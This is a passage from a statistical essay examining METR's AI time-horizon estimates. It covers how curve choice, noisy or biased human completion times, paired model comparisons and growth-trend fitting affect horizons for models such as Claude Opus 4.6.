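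- The *reliability ceiling* multiplies the logistic probability by 0.995, so that every task has at least a 1-in-200 chance of failure. Research on human error rates at trivial tasks inspired the number, which Barry did not choose carefully.
- The *Cauchy curve* approaches 100% much more slowly than the logistic curve does, so a failure on an easy task is less surprising.
- The *Weibull curve* comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. It can be written as p = 2^(−(t/h)^k), which is the half-life curve with an extra parameter, k. If k is below 1, the agent's rate of failure declines as a task goes on.

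Others keep the logistic curve but minimise squared error. A failure on a task with a predicted 99.9% chance of success then adds four times as much to the total error as a failure at 50%, rather than ten times. Barry also tried methods that assume no formula, including a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length and a local regression on the nearest half of the tasks.

The final alternative is a logistic curve with one slope for all agents. The next table gives horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, calculated from percentages in Barry's note.

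| Method | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope for each agent | 12.0 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 1 hour 8 minutes |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 1 hour 36 minutes |

Across all the methods, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. METR's standard curve gave a 50% horizon near the top of its range and an 80% horizon near the bottom of its range, as expected if the curve is too shallow. The spread was generally smaller for other models.

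The reliability ceiling reverses only part of the three-hour fall in the short-task experiment, likely because Claude Opus 4.6 fails easy tasks more often than once in 200 attempts.

A factor of 1.5 is small compared with the published interval, whose upper limit is 13 times its lower limit, but the bootstrap used to calculate that interval doesn't account for errors in the assumed curve.

### What a shared slope borrows

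Barry compared the methods by leaving out each AI model's runs on one task family at a time, refitting the curve, and checking how well it predicted the missing runs. The shared slope did best on both squared error and log-likelihood. Barry had first tried pulling each model's slope part of the way towards the average, and predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger.

When the models share a slope, the weaker models' results largely determine how quickly success falls with task length. A strong model's own results are then needed only to place its curve along the duration scale.

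If the slope is fixed, an agent's estimated horizon depends only on its weighted total of passes, so no failure can raise the estimate, even on an easy task. A failure on a 15-second task lowers the horizon exactly as much as a failure on a 24-hour task of the same weight, by about 6% for the 12-hour agent on TH1.1.

However, the shared slope may be wrong for a particular agent. The horizons in the table imply a shared slope of about 0.58, compared with 0.41 for Claude Opus 4.6 alone. If the model's success rate declines unusually slowly as tasks get longer, the shared-slope estimate of 8.4 hours is too low. Its results on easy tasks can't show whether this is the case, because occasional lapses would produce the same shallow fit.

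The shared slope predicts better, but that doesn't prove every agent has the same slope. The test averages over all models and uses tasks of at most 30 hours. Local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the logistic variants did nearly as well. Still, the result suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more error through noise than it removes, which makes 8.4 hours at least as defensible as 12.

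### When difficulty doesn't rise steadily with time

All the logistic versions assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian drop that assumption. Their first model replaces log₂ t with a flexible function of it:

log-odds of success = αⱼ − β f(log₂ t)

Here αⱼ is the ability of agent j. The function f, which converts human time to difficulty for AI, is a spline (a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces) that can never decrease. All 26 AI models share the same f and the same β. Barry had also tried splines, but he fitted a separate one for each model, and they did worse than the shared-slope logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because no single model has enough results to determine the shape of its own spline well.

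Their second model is a full item-response model. Each task has its own difficulty, the sum of three parts:

1. the difficulty that f gives for its human time
2. a random amount shared by all tasks in its family
3. a random amount for the task itself

The model also allows repeated runs of the same task to agree more often than chance, so extra runs count for less. Nguyen and Fithian get a success curve by averaging over the difficulties that tasks of each length can have.

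In cross-validation on five groups of task families, both models beat the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the straight-line assumption fits worst. For most individual AI models, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The fit is poor because f has a flat region between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some horizons in this region fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

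For the strongest models, both new curves nearly match the shared-slope logistic curve. The flat region therefore does not explain why Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 8.4 hours with a shared slope and 12 hours with its own slope.

The paper also plots the AI models' abilities without converting them back to human time. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the second model's horizons do. A straight-line fit uses results from the whole suite, so it can rank abilities well even where it converts them to hours inaccurately.

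That conversion is the main risk for future measurements. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there is no reason to expect the roughly linear relationship to continue beyond 30 hours, where f could be unusually flat or steep. Suppose all tasks between 30 and 120 hours were equally difficult. An agent with a success rate slightly below 50% on them would have a horizon just under 30 hours, while one with a rate slightly above 50% would have a horizon just over 120 hours. A logistic curve fitted to shorter tasks would not show this, and the parts of METR's intervals above 30 hours depend entirely on such a curve.

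### Horizons at 80% and 99%

If the logistic curve is right and its slope is known, the tasks that locate the 50% point also help locate every other horizon, because the slope fixes the distances between them. When the slope is estimated, the error in a horizon grows with its distance from the weighted average task length. The next table gives results for the agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 on TH1.1. The last column counts independent tasks placed exactly at the horizon in question, with the slope known.

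| Success level | Time horizon | 95% interval from TH1.1 | Tasks needed for ± 1 doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 6.1 to 24 hours | 43 |
| 80% | 2.4 hours | 1.4 to 4.3 hours | 67 |
| 99% | 3.6 minutes | 36 seconds to 21 minutes | 1,078 |

The 80% horizon has a slightly narrower interval than the 50% horizon because it lies closer to most of the tasks. It is still more sensitive to the choice of curve, as Barry's comparison showed. A good estimate that doesn't rely on the curve needs many tasks that take around one to four hours.

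A 99% horizon is much harder to measure, and changing the assumed curve can move it by more than the full width of the interval in the table. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Toby Ord, 2026) discusses Gus Hamilton's Weibull fits to METR's data, in which the shape parameter k was below 1 for every AI model and usually about 0.6. The Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon was a twentieth of the logistic estimate. The logistic curve fitted slightly better overall, but Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he considers it more plausible before looking at the data. He concludes that the data can't settle which curve is right.

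The alternative is to measure success on short tasks directly. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of human time. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 if the tasks are independent, so a perfect score would be fairly good evidence of a success rate above 99%. TH1.1 has only about 15 tasks per doubling of human time between one minute and eight hours.

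The tasks have to be diverse because a narrow set could miss the kind of problem the agent fails at in actual use. They also have to be almost free of faults. Kwa points out that if 2% of tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. METR adds that the tasks would need to be very short, which makes them harder to design and human completion times harder to measure reliably.

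Kwa would prefer a monotone spline for measuring high success rates with a large enough benchmark. METR has not used one, partly because its suite has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters and partly because of computing time. Reproducing METR's analysis already takes about 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for the bootstrap.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

In February 2026, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Moss fitted a Bayesian item-response model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. An 80% horizon can then mean two things. The *typical* horizon is the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty. The *marginal* horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of passing a randomly chosen task.

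Suppose half the tasks of each length are as hard as average tasks three doublings longer, and the other half are as easy as average tasks three doublings shorter. Suppose also that the slope is 1.2 for tasks of known difficulty. At the length where the agent would have an 80% success rate on an average task, it passes 99% of the easy half but only 10% of the hard half, or 55% overall. To pass 80% of all tasks, it needs tasks less than a quarter as long. The 50% horizon is the same whether it is defined by average tasks or by all tasks, because the easy and hard halves balance at that length.

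Moss argued that the marginal horizon is the useful one and that METR reports something close to the typical one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, while Moss's model gave 21 minutes for the typical horizon and 0.8 minutes for the marginal one.

Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits the curve to all runs on all tasks, easy and hard, without ever estimating the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, so differences in difficulty already make the curve shallower. For the newest model in the analysis, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes. That is between Moss's typical estimate of about 110 minutes and marginal estimate of about 5 minutes.

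Barry agreed with Moss that the marginal horizon is the right target, but Barry's separate Bayesian model gave 80% horizons for recent AI models that were about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss's model treated errors in human times as real differences in difficulty. Many of the times are rough expert estimates, and their errors make tasks of the same nominal length look more varied in difficulty than they are. Barry's model handled timed and estimated tasks separately.

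Moss conceded that it was wrong to say METR's method gives the typical horizon, but doubted that it gives the marginal one either, because METR doesn't explicitly average over task difficulties. Moss also acknowledged that a proper estimate would have to model the human times, and thought current 80% horizons depend heavily on prior assumptions.

METR has the stronger argument about what its curve estimates. A curve fitted to pooled results approximates the average success rate at each length, whether or not the method models difficulty separately. Nguyen and Fithian's second model provides a check because it explicitly averages over task difficulty. If METR's approach missed most of the effect of varying difficulty, the two curves should differ widely at 80% success, but for the strongest models they nearly coincide when the logistic curve has a shared slope. A tenfold overstatement therefore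 looks unlikely, though the gap between Moss's and Barry's estimates shows how much an 80% horizon can depend on the treatment of human times.

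## Uncertain human times for long tasks

METR places every task on the success curve at an exact human time. But for most of the longest tasks in TH1.1, METR has only an estimate of that time, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Such errors can change a strong agent's 50% time horizon about as much as the choice of curve does.

### How METR sets a human time

METR uses the geometric mean to average the successful timed attempts at a task, known as baselines. This averages times on a log scale, so the mean of 2 hours and 8 hours is 4 hours rather than 5. Kwa and colleagues chose it because people's times on one task are roughly symmetric on a log scale, and because it predicts AI success better than the ordinary mean. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa estimates that the ordinary mean would make the times about 25% longer.

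METR staff timed the very short SWAA tasks with a special web app, because the usual setup can add tens of seconds to each attempt. For the research problems in RE-Bench, METR uses a fixed human time of eight hours, which is how long participants had to get the best score they could. Their average score is the pass mark.

If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates how long it would take, sometimes with help from an expert. For TH1, the researchers drew on trial runs that hadn't followed the strict baseline rules and on how long similar tasks had taken.

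Nguyen and Fithian's 29% figure implies that about 66 tasks in TH1.1 have estimated times. According to METR's release notes, 26 of them take eight hours or more. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| Human time | Tasks in TH1.1 | Tasks with an estimated time | Share estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 minute to 8 hours | 131 | about 40 | about 31% |
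| 8 hours or more | 31 | 26 | 84% |

TH1 had measured times for 6 of its 14 long tasks, while TH1.1 has them for only 5 of 31. The release notes don't identify the five, but they may be the RE-Bench tasks, since TH1.1 also has five of those. If so, METR has no record of how long people take to finish any of its long tasks, because the RE-Bench participants worked for a fixed eight hours.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the lack of measured human times as one reason not to take Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally. Cotra, who works at METR, considers horizons for the latest models much noisier than those from 2025.

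### How far off the times are

In a March 2026 note for METR, Barry measured the noise in human times from both timed attempts and estimates. For timed attempts, Barry used tasks that several people had completed and modelled each person's time as the task's true time multiplied by a random factor. For estimates, Barry used tasks that were estimated first and later completed in timed attempts, and treated the times from those successful attempts as the truth.

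About 80% of single attempts fall within roughly a factor of three of the true value, and 80% of estimates fall within roughly a factor of four. The next table converts Barry's figures to doublings and adds the case of three successful attempts, about the average number for METR's timed tasks.

| Source of the human time | Typical error (one standard deviation) | Range that contains 80% of values |
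|---|---|---|
| One timed attempt | 1.1 doublings | within a factor of 2.7 |
| Geometric mean of three attempts | 0.65 doublings | within a factor of 1.8 |
| Estimate | 1.5 doublings | within a factor of 3.8 |

If a task truly takes eight hours, the estimate has an 80% chance of falling between about 2 and 31 hours. About half of all estimates are wrong by more than a factor of two.

The noise could be greater for the longest tasks. Barry could only check estimates for tasks that somebody later completed, and many of the longest tasks have an estimate because nobody has completed them. In a comment on Moss's analysis, Barry also recalled hearing, but was not certain, that for some tasks only 60% of estimates were within a factor of three of the baselines, whereas the figures in the note imply about 70%. If 60% is right, the range that contains 80% of estimates widens from a factor of about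 four to about five.

### Why the longest recorded times tend to be too long

Even if overestimates and underestimates are equally common across the whole suite, overestimates will be more common among the tasks with the longest recorded times. A task can be in this group because it is very long or because its recorded time is much too high. If the suite has few very long tasks, many of the tasks in this group will be there because their times were overestimated.

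For example, suppose a suite has 40 tasks that truly take 4 hours, 20 that take 8 hours and 8 that take 16 hours. For each length, the estimator halves the time of a quarter of the tasks, doubles the time of another quarter and gets the rest right. Eleven tasks then have a recorded time of 16 hours or more:

- Nine have a recorded time of 16 hours. Five of them truly take 8 hours, and four take 16.
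- Two have a recorded time of 32 hours. Both truly take 16.

Seven of the eleven human times are too long, and none is too short. A time of 16 hours could be an underestimate only if the task actually took 32 hours, and the suite has no 32-hour tasks.

Now suppose an agent has a true horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6. It will do better on the tasks with long recorded times than it would if those times were right:

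| Recorded time | Expected pass rate if the times are right | Actual expected pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50% | 55% |
| 16 hours | 35% | 44% |
| 32 hours | 23% | 35% |

A logistic curve through the actual pass rates at 8 and 16 hours crosses 50% at about 11 hours, so the estimation errors raise this agent's apparent horizon by more than a third. More tasks with the same mix of lengths and errors would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 11 hours. Adding tasks that truly take 32 or 64 hours would reduce this bias, because some of their times would be underestimated, which would offset the overestimates.

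Noisy times also flatten the success curve. If tasks are spread evenly and all have estimated times, an agent with a slope of 0.71 against true times will have a slope of about 0.6 against the recorded ones. If the agent's horizon is well below the longest tasks in the suite, this barely changes its 50% horizon but shortens its 80% horizon by about a fifth. An agent whose horizon is close to the longest tasks also gets a higher 50% horizon, for the same reason that failures on easy tasks raise the 50% horizon.

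### Capping times at eight hours

Barry's simplest check was to lower every human time above eight hours to eight. This changes at most 26 tasks, because the five RE-Bench tasks are already at eight hours. Barry chose eight hours because there are good reasons to think several tasks take at least that long.

The cap lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%. A reduction of that size would lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to between 10 and 11. Older models and 80% horizons changed less.

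Some of this fall would occur even if all the original times were right, since shortening tasks shortens the horizons fitted to them. Some models' horizons stayed above eight hours, which Barry takes as a sign that gross overestimates of the longest tasks don't explain the high figures. That seems reasonable for errors like a 30-hour estimate that should have been 10. But the cap doesn't correct a two-hour task recorded as six hours, as Barry acknowledges, and errors of that size are common. It also gives all 31 long tasks the same length, so the fit can't use any real differences in length between them.

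### Adding noise to estimate its effect

Barry's other check was SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). This method adds more errors to the recorded times to see which way the horizon moves, since nobody can remove the errors already there.

1. Choose an amount of extra noise, λ. At λ = 1, the added noise has the same variance as the noise Barry thinks the times already contain.
2. Multiply each human time by a random factor. The factors vary most for estimates and less for tasks with several successful baselines. SWAA times stay as they are.
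3. Refit the success curve. Repeat with 200 noisy datasets for each value of λ.
4. Fit an exponential curve to the horizons as λ rises, and extend it back to λ = −1, which represents times without noise.

For Claude Opus 4.6 with METR's standard model, this gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the published estimate. Because the form is exponential, doubling the noise variance would raise the horizon by about 57% on average. But at about that noise level, 95% of the individual simulations fell between no change and an increase of 150%.

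Barry repeated the procedure with several of the other success curves and on the private tasks alone.

| Method | 50% time horizon, all tasks | After noise adjustment | After noise adjustment, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours |
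| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours |

The noise adjustment lowers the shared-slope estimate by only 6%, because noise raises a strong model's horizon mainly by flattening that model's own curve, and a shared slope largely prevents this. Both methods correct for the same flattening, so their agreement on about eight hours is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods would be. The private-task figures lie at the very bottom of METR's published interval.

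SIMEX did not substantially change the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, because those models had enough headroom for errors in both directions to cancel. Their 80% horizons rose when Barry adjusted for noise, as expected if noise had made the curves too shallow.

SIMEX extrapolates into a region with no data and depends on Barry's estimate of the noise being right. With local regression, some of the noisy datasets gave curves that never crossed 50%, so the method produced no 50% horizon. Barry concludes that the true reduction for frontier models could be from 0% to 60%. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, at least for random errors.

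### Failed human attempts

METR's timed tasks have a bias in the opposite direction, because METR counts only the times of people who succeed. Of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks that Kwa and colleagues used for TH1, only 286 succeeded, and on the longer tasks the success rate was often below half. People who finish a hard task are likely to be the faster ones, so their times make the task look shorter than it would be for a typical participant.

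Suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish, in 4 and 6 hours, and the other two give up after 8 hours. METR's method gives a human time of 4.9 hours. If we instead assume that the two who gave up just needed more than 8 hours, and that times vary between people as much as Barry found, the most likely typical time is 8.7 hours.

That calculation could overcorrect. Kwa and colleagues dropped failures partly because many had causes that don't apply to AI agents, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise. METR's payment scheme also made it profitable to guess or give up early and move on to another task. If the two people in the example left for such reasons, 4.9 hours may be about right.

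Kwa and colleagues expected the times of long tasks to be underestimates because failed baselines are ignored, while Barry expects the longest times to be overestimates because of the selection effect. Both can be right, because ignoring failures directly affects tasks with baselines, most of which take less than eight hours, and the selection effect is strongest among the longest tasks, most of which have estimates. Estimators who used successful baselines as a guide may also have carried some of the downward bias into their estimates.

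### The November 2026 reanalysis

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) measures several of these effects together. The analysis, published on 29 November 2026 by a pseudonymous LessWrong author, replaces METR's fixed human times with uncertain ones and carries that uncertainty through to the horizons. It accounts for the small number of attempts at each task, failed attempts, and the rough estimates METR uses when nobody succeeded. The code is public, and AI wrote almost all of it.

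| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% time horizons |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in the human times | Intervals 14% wider |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons 28–47% higher |
| Add a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons 2.3 times higher or lower |

A 14% increase in width is equivalent to removing nearly a quarter of METR's tasks. If each side of the interval widens by 14%, measured in doublings, Claude Opus 4.6's interval would go from 5–66 hours to about 4.4–84 hours. The increase is modest partly because METR's bootstrap resamples whole tasks, which already captures some of the random error in their human times.

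In the reanalysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss warned that the intervals were too narrow because the model treated human times as known, and that this "could be a big deal". ErnestScribbler's figure suggests that the effect on METR's own intervals is fairly small, as long as the errors in human times are random.

The effect of failed attempts is larger and works in the opposite direction to Barry's noise adjustment. Applying both to Claude Opus 4.6 gives 7.6 hours multiplied by 1.28 to 1.47, or about 10 to 11 hours, not far from the published 12. This is only a rough guide, because the corrections come from different models and ErnestScribbler's range may not fit this agent. But if dropping failures has shortened the human times, correcting for noise alone could easily make the estimate worse.

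### Random error and shared bias

The systematic error in the last row of the table is far more damaging than random noise, because adding tasks does not reduce it. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 is close to one standard deviation in Barry's data on single attempts, which is a factor of 2.2. For Claude Opus 4.6, an error of up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction would put the horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

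Independent errors in estimated human times mostly cancel. Suppose an agent's horizon depends on 26 tasks near its 50% point, all with estimated times, and the slope of the success curve is known. Errors of 1.5 doublings per task would typically move the horizon by 1.5/√26, or 0.3 doublings, which is about 23%. With four times as many tasks, the typical shift would be about 11%.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR recruited participants mainly through its employees' professional networks, had only about three successful baselines per task, and paid people by the hour, which rewarded slow work. The small number of baselines mostly adds random error, which averages out over many tasks. Recruitment and pay are plausible sources of shared bias because they could affect every task in the same way.

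It is unclear whether pay biased the recorded times up or down. Participants earned $50–100 an hour, which could have encouraged slow work, but they also received a bonus for succeeding and a larger one for finishing faster than everyone else. If METR's network consists of unusually capable engineers, typical engineers would need longer than the recorded times, and the horizons are too low for comparing AI agents with typical engineers.

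Familiarity with the project probably matters more than either. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from one of METR's own software projects, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. METR's use of a newcomer's time is more a choice than an error, but the gap between newcomers and maintainers is larger than any of the adjustments above.

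Errors in estimated human times distort the ratio between two agents' horizons if they grow or shrink with task length, but not if every estimate is off by the same factor. If METR's estimates were twice the true times for tasks over eight hours and correct for the rest, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon would be far too high, while that of a model with a one-hour horizon would hardly change.

Some evidence suggests that human times are biased by an amount that varies with task length. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead makes short tasks look too long but adds little to an eight-hour task. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that stronger participants attempted the harder tasks, which would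 make long tasks look too short. This can't be tested with the public data, so ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed. A bias that varies with length could also change the estimated pace of progress, which barely changed in ErnestScribbler's other tests.

METR could detect a shared bias in its estimates by timing people on a random sample of the long tasks. If errors were as large as Barry found, three successful attempts at each of ten tasks would measure the average bias to within a factor of about two. That precision would reveal a fourfold overestimate but would not distinguish a 12-hour horizon from an 8-hour one.

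## Comparing models and estimating growth from imprecise horizons

Most people who look at METR's chart want to know which model is better or how fast models are improving, and don't need to know whether Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 8 hours or 12. Both questions are about differences between horizons, and a difference can be estimated more precisely than either horizon.

### Two agents on the same tasks

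Suppose two agents each make one attempt at the same 50 independent eight-hour tasks, with these results:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 24 | 1 |
| **A fails** | 9 | 16 |

Agent A passes 25 tasks and agent B passes 33. If the slope is known to be 0.6, A's horizon is 8 hours (95% interval 4 to 15) and B's is 17 hours (9 to 37), so the intervals overlap. If the agents had attempted different sets of tasks, the gap in their pass rates would be 16 points, plus or minus 19, and B might have had the easier set.

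But both agents attempted the same 50 tasks. They had the same result on 40, which favors neither agent, and B won nine of the other ten. Two equally good agents would split those ten at least that unevenly only about 2% of the time. The gap calculated from the paired results is 16 points, plus or minus 12, so B is probably better even though their separate intervals overlap.

The same reasoning applies to horizons. If two horizons have the same standard error, SE, and their errors have correlation r, then

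SE of the difference = SE × √(2(1 − r))

When r is 0.5, the difference is as uncertain as a single horizon. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa writes that error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller" because the models' results are correlated. If he means smaller than those of a single horizon, r is slightly above 0.5. An interval of a factor of two either way for one model then implies an interval of nearly a factor of two either way for the ratio between models. Kwa therefore sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

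The published intervals can't be combined to get an interval for the ratio of two models' horizons. Barry explains in a modelling note for METR (2026) that the bootstrap runs independently for each model, so one model's resampled suites don't match another's. A paired bootstrap would draw the same families and tasks for both models in each resample, fit both curves and record the ratio.

When METR switched its testing software from Vivaria to Inspect, it compared five models' scores under both using a paired t-test, which looks at the difference in score on each task. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, although o3's two horizon intervals, 49 to 171 minutes and 39 to 150 minutes, mostly overlap. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third with Inspect, a larger change than o3's, but its scores did not differ significantly. The t-test gives every task equal weight, whereas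 a few long tasks can greatly change a strong model's horizon.

### When pairing fails

Comparing agents on the same tasks removes the luck of drawing tasks that are hard for every agent, but not the luck of drawing tasks that happen to suit one of them.

On the full suite, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is more than twice as long as Claude Opus 4.5's. On private tasks alone, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 7.2 hours, which would be about one and a half times Claude Opus 4.5's if the older model's horizon changes as little as most models' do. Most of the difference comes from four RE-Bench tasks that may test a single skill. A paired bootstrap that treated them as four independent families would overstate how certain the lead is. If the four tasks amount to one observation, reanalyzing the same results can't show whether Claude Opus 4.6 would keep its lead on other long tasks.

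Fitting a separate slope for each model can also rank models in the wrong order. A model that matched Claude Opus 4.6 on every task of 15 minutes or more and passed every shorter one would be at least as good on every task in the suite. But Barry's experiment with altered results shows that METR's standard fit would give it a horizon of 9 hours, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. A paired comparison of pass rates or a fit with a shared slope would rank the two correctly.

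### Why a growth rate can be steadier

To estimate growth, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The line's slope is the number of doublings per month, and the doubling time is one divided by that. If the models' errors are independent and have standard deviation s, the standard error of the growth rate is

s / √(Σ(x − x̄)²)

where x is a model's release date and x̄ is the average date. The denominator grows with the number of models and, more importantly, with how far apart their dates are.

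Suppose 12 models are released at equal intervals over three years, and their true horizons double every 4.3 months. Each horizon estimate has a standard error of half a doubling, so its 95% interval is about a factor of two either way. The 95% interval for the doubling time fitted to all 12 models is only 3.9 to 4.8 months, because horizons grow by more than eight doublings over the three years and errors of one doubling barely change the slope of the fitted line. With four models spread over a single year, the interval is 2.9 to 8.1 months.

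This is why Kwa thinks the long-run trend is more reliable than any single horizon. He points out that the slope would be about the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

### Errors that bend the trend

Real errors are correlated across models, and their effect depends on which models share them. An error that inflates every human completion time by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged, but one that inflates only the times for long tasks raises recent models' horizons and makes growth look faster than it was.

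The size of this effect depends on the period. The next table shows growth calculated from the first and last models alone, before and after halving the last model's horizon.

| Period | Doublings | Doubling time | Doubling time if the last horizon is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6, seven years | 14.4 | 5.8 months | 6.3 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, about one year | 3.6 | 3.3 months | 4.6 months |

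A twofold error in the longest horizons lengthens the doubling time by 7% over seven years and by 39% over one year. Kwa makes both points in his note. Task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so an error that grows with them should have little effect on the long-run doubling time. However, his colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

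The November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, which treats human times as uncertain, fits this pattern. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, far less than the horizons did. The exception is a bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test. If stronger participants attempted the harder tasks, recent models' horizons are too low and true growth is faster than measured.

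### How TH1.1 changed the trend

Changing the suite affected the growth rate more than ErnestScribbler's adjustments did. METR published doubling times for both suites over three periods. The annual growth factors below follow from those doubling times.

| Models included | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6 times on both |
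| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 4.6 times, then 6.9 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10 times, then 17 |

The two trends since 2019 agree partly because they use the same old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not rerun on the new suite. A straight line fits the TH1.1 version slightly less well.

The trend since 2023 became steeper because horizon estimates fell for models at the start of the period and rose for those at the end. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%.

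METR again attributes the shift to the added tasks, whose slightly different difficulty would produce a slightly different underlying trend. It considers the new suite an improvement and the shift a natural result of updating the tasks. The two trends are also based on somewhat different sets of models, because METR re-estimated only 14 of the original 33.

The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old interval, whose lower bound was 129 days. This is limited reassurance, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share most of their tasks.

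*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and finds a growth rate fairly close to METR's. It estimates a doubling time of 4.8 months (3.8 to 5.8), or about 146 days, from mid-2023 to February 2026. Its horizons are much longer than METR's, at 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (roughly three times METR's figure) and 24 minutes for GPT-4 (roughly seven times).

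### The shape of growth

A straight line on METR's chart means exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* uses Moss's Bayesian model to compare a straight-line trend in ability with three alternatives: a quadratic curve that keeps accelerating, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-shaped curve that levels off. All four fit the TH1.1 results about equally well but give very different forecasts.

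| Growth in ability | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
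| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

Moss associates the second threshold with fully automated coding in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. For the straight line, Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1), the same as METR's 131 days.

Unsurprisingly, the fits can't separate these shapes. In the example of 12 models over three years, a curve would be reliably distinguishable from a straight line only if the doubling time fell from about seven months at the start to about three at the end. The errors in the individual horizons would hide a smaller change.

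Kwa replied that there are data back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the shapes probably wouldn't fit the earlier trend. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would do best over the whole period. Moss then refitted all four shapes to the merged TH1 and TH1.1 data, and they still fitted about equally well. The older models revealed a kink, which a single smooth curve doesn't fit well. Moss had considered two straight lines joined at a break around the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but did not fit them, although this shape looks most plausible by eye.

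METR defends the exponential trend on its measurements page. An exponential fitted the original data, from 2019 to March 2025, far better than a linear or hyperbolic trend in the horizon itself. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling. The second reason is a good argument against forecasting with an S-curve, but it doesn't show that growth has no ceiling.

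*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes, as a reason for a slowdown, that the abilities of base models grew exponentially and then levelled off, while rapid improvements in reasoning kept overall performance rising for a time. Results from later in 2026 count against this hypothesis. *Think Fast* (2026) measured horizons for models that answer without writing out any reasoning, and found that these horizons still double roughly once a year. An exponential fitted them more naturally than a straight line or a hyperbola. For agents that do reason, Kinniment and colleagues concluded in November that capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly.

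The shape of the growth curve also depends on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they found that equal multiples of human time don't always represent equal gains in ability. If that is also true beyond 30 hours, horizon growth could speed up or slow down there even if ability keeps growing at the same pace.

### What the data can support

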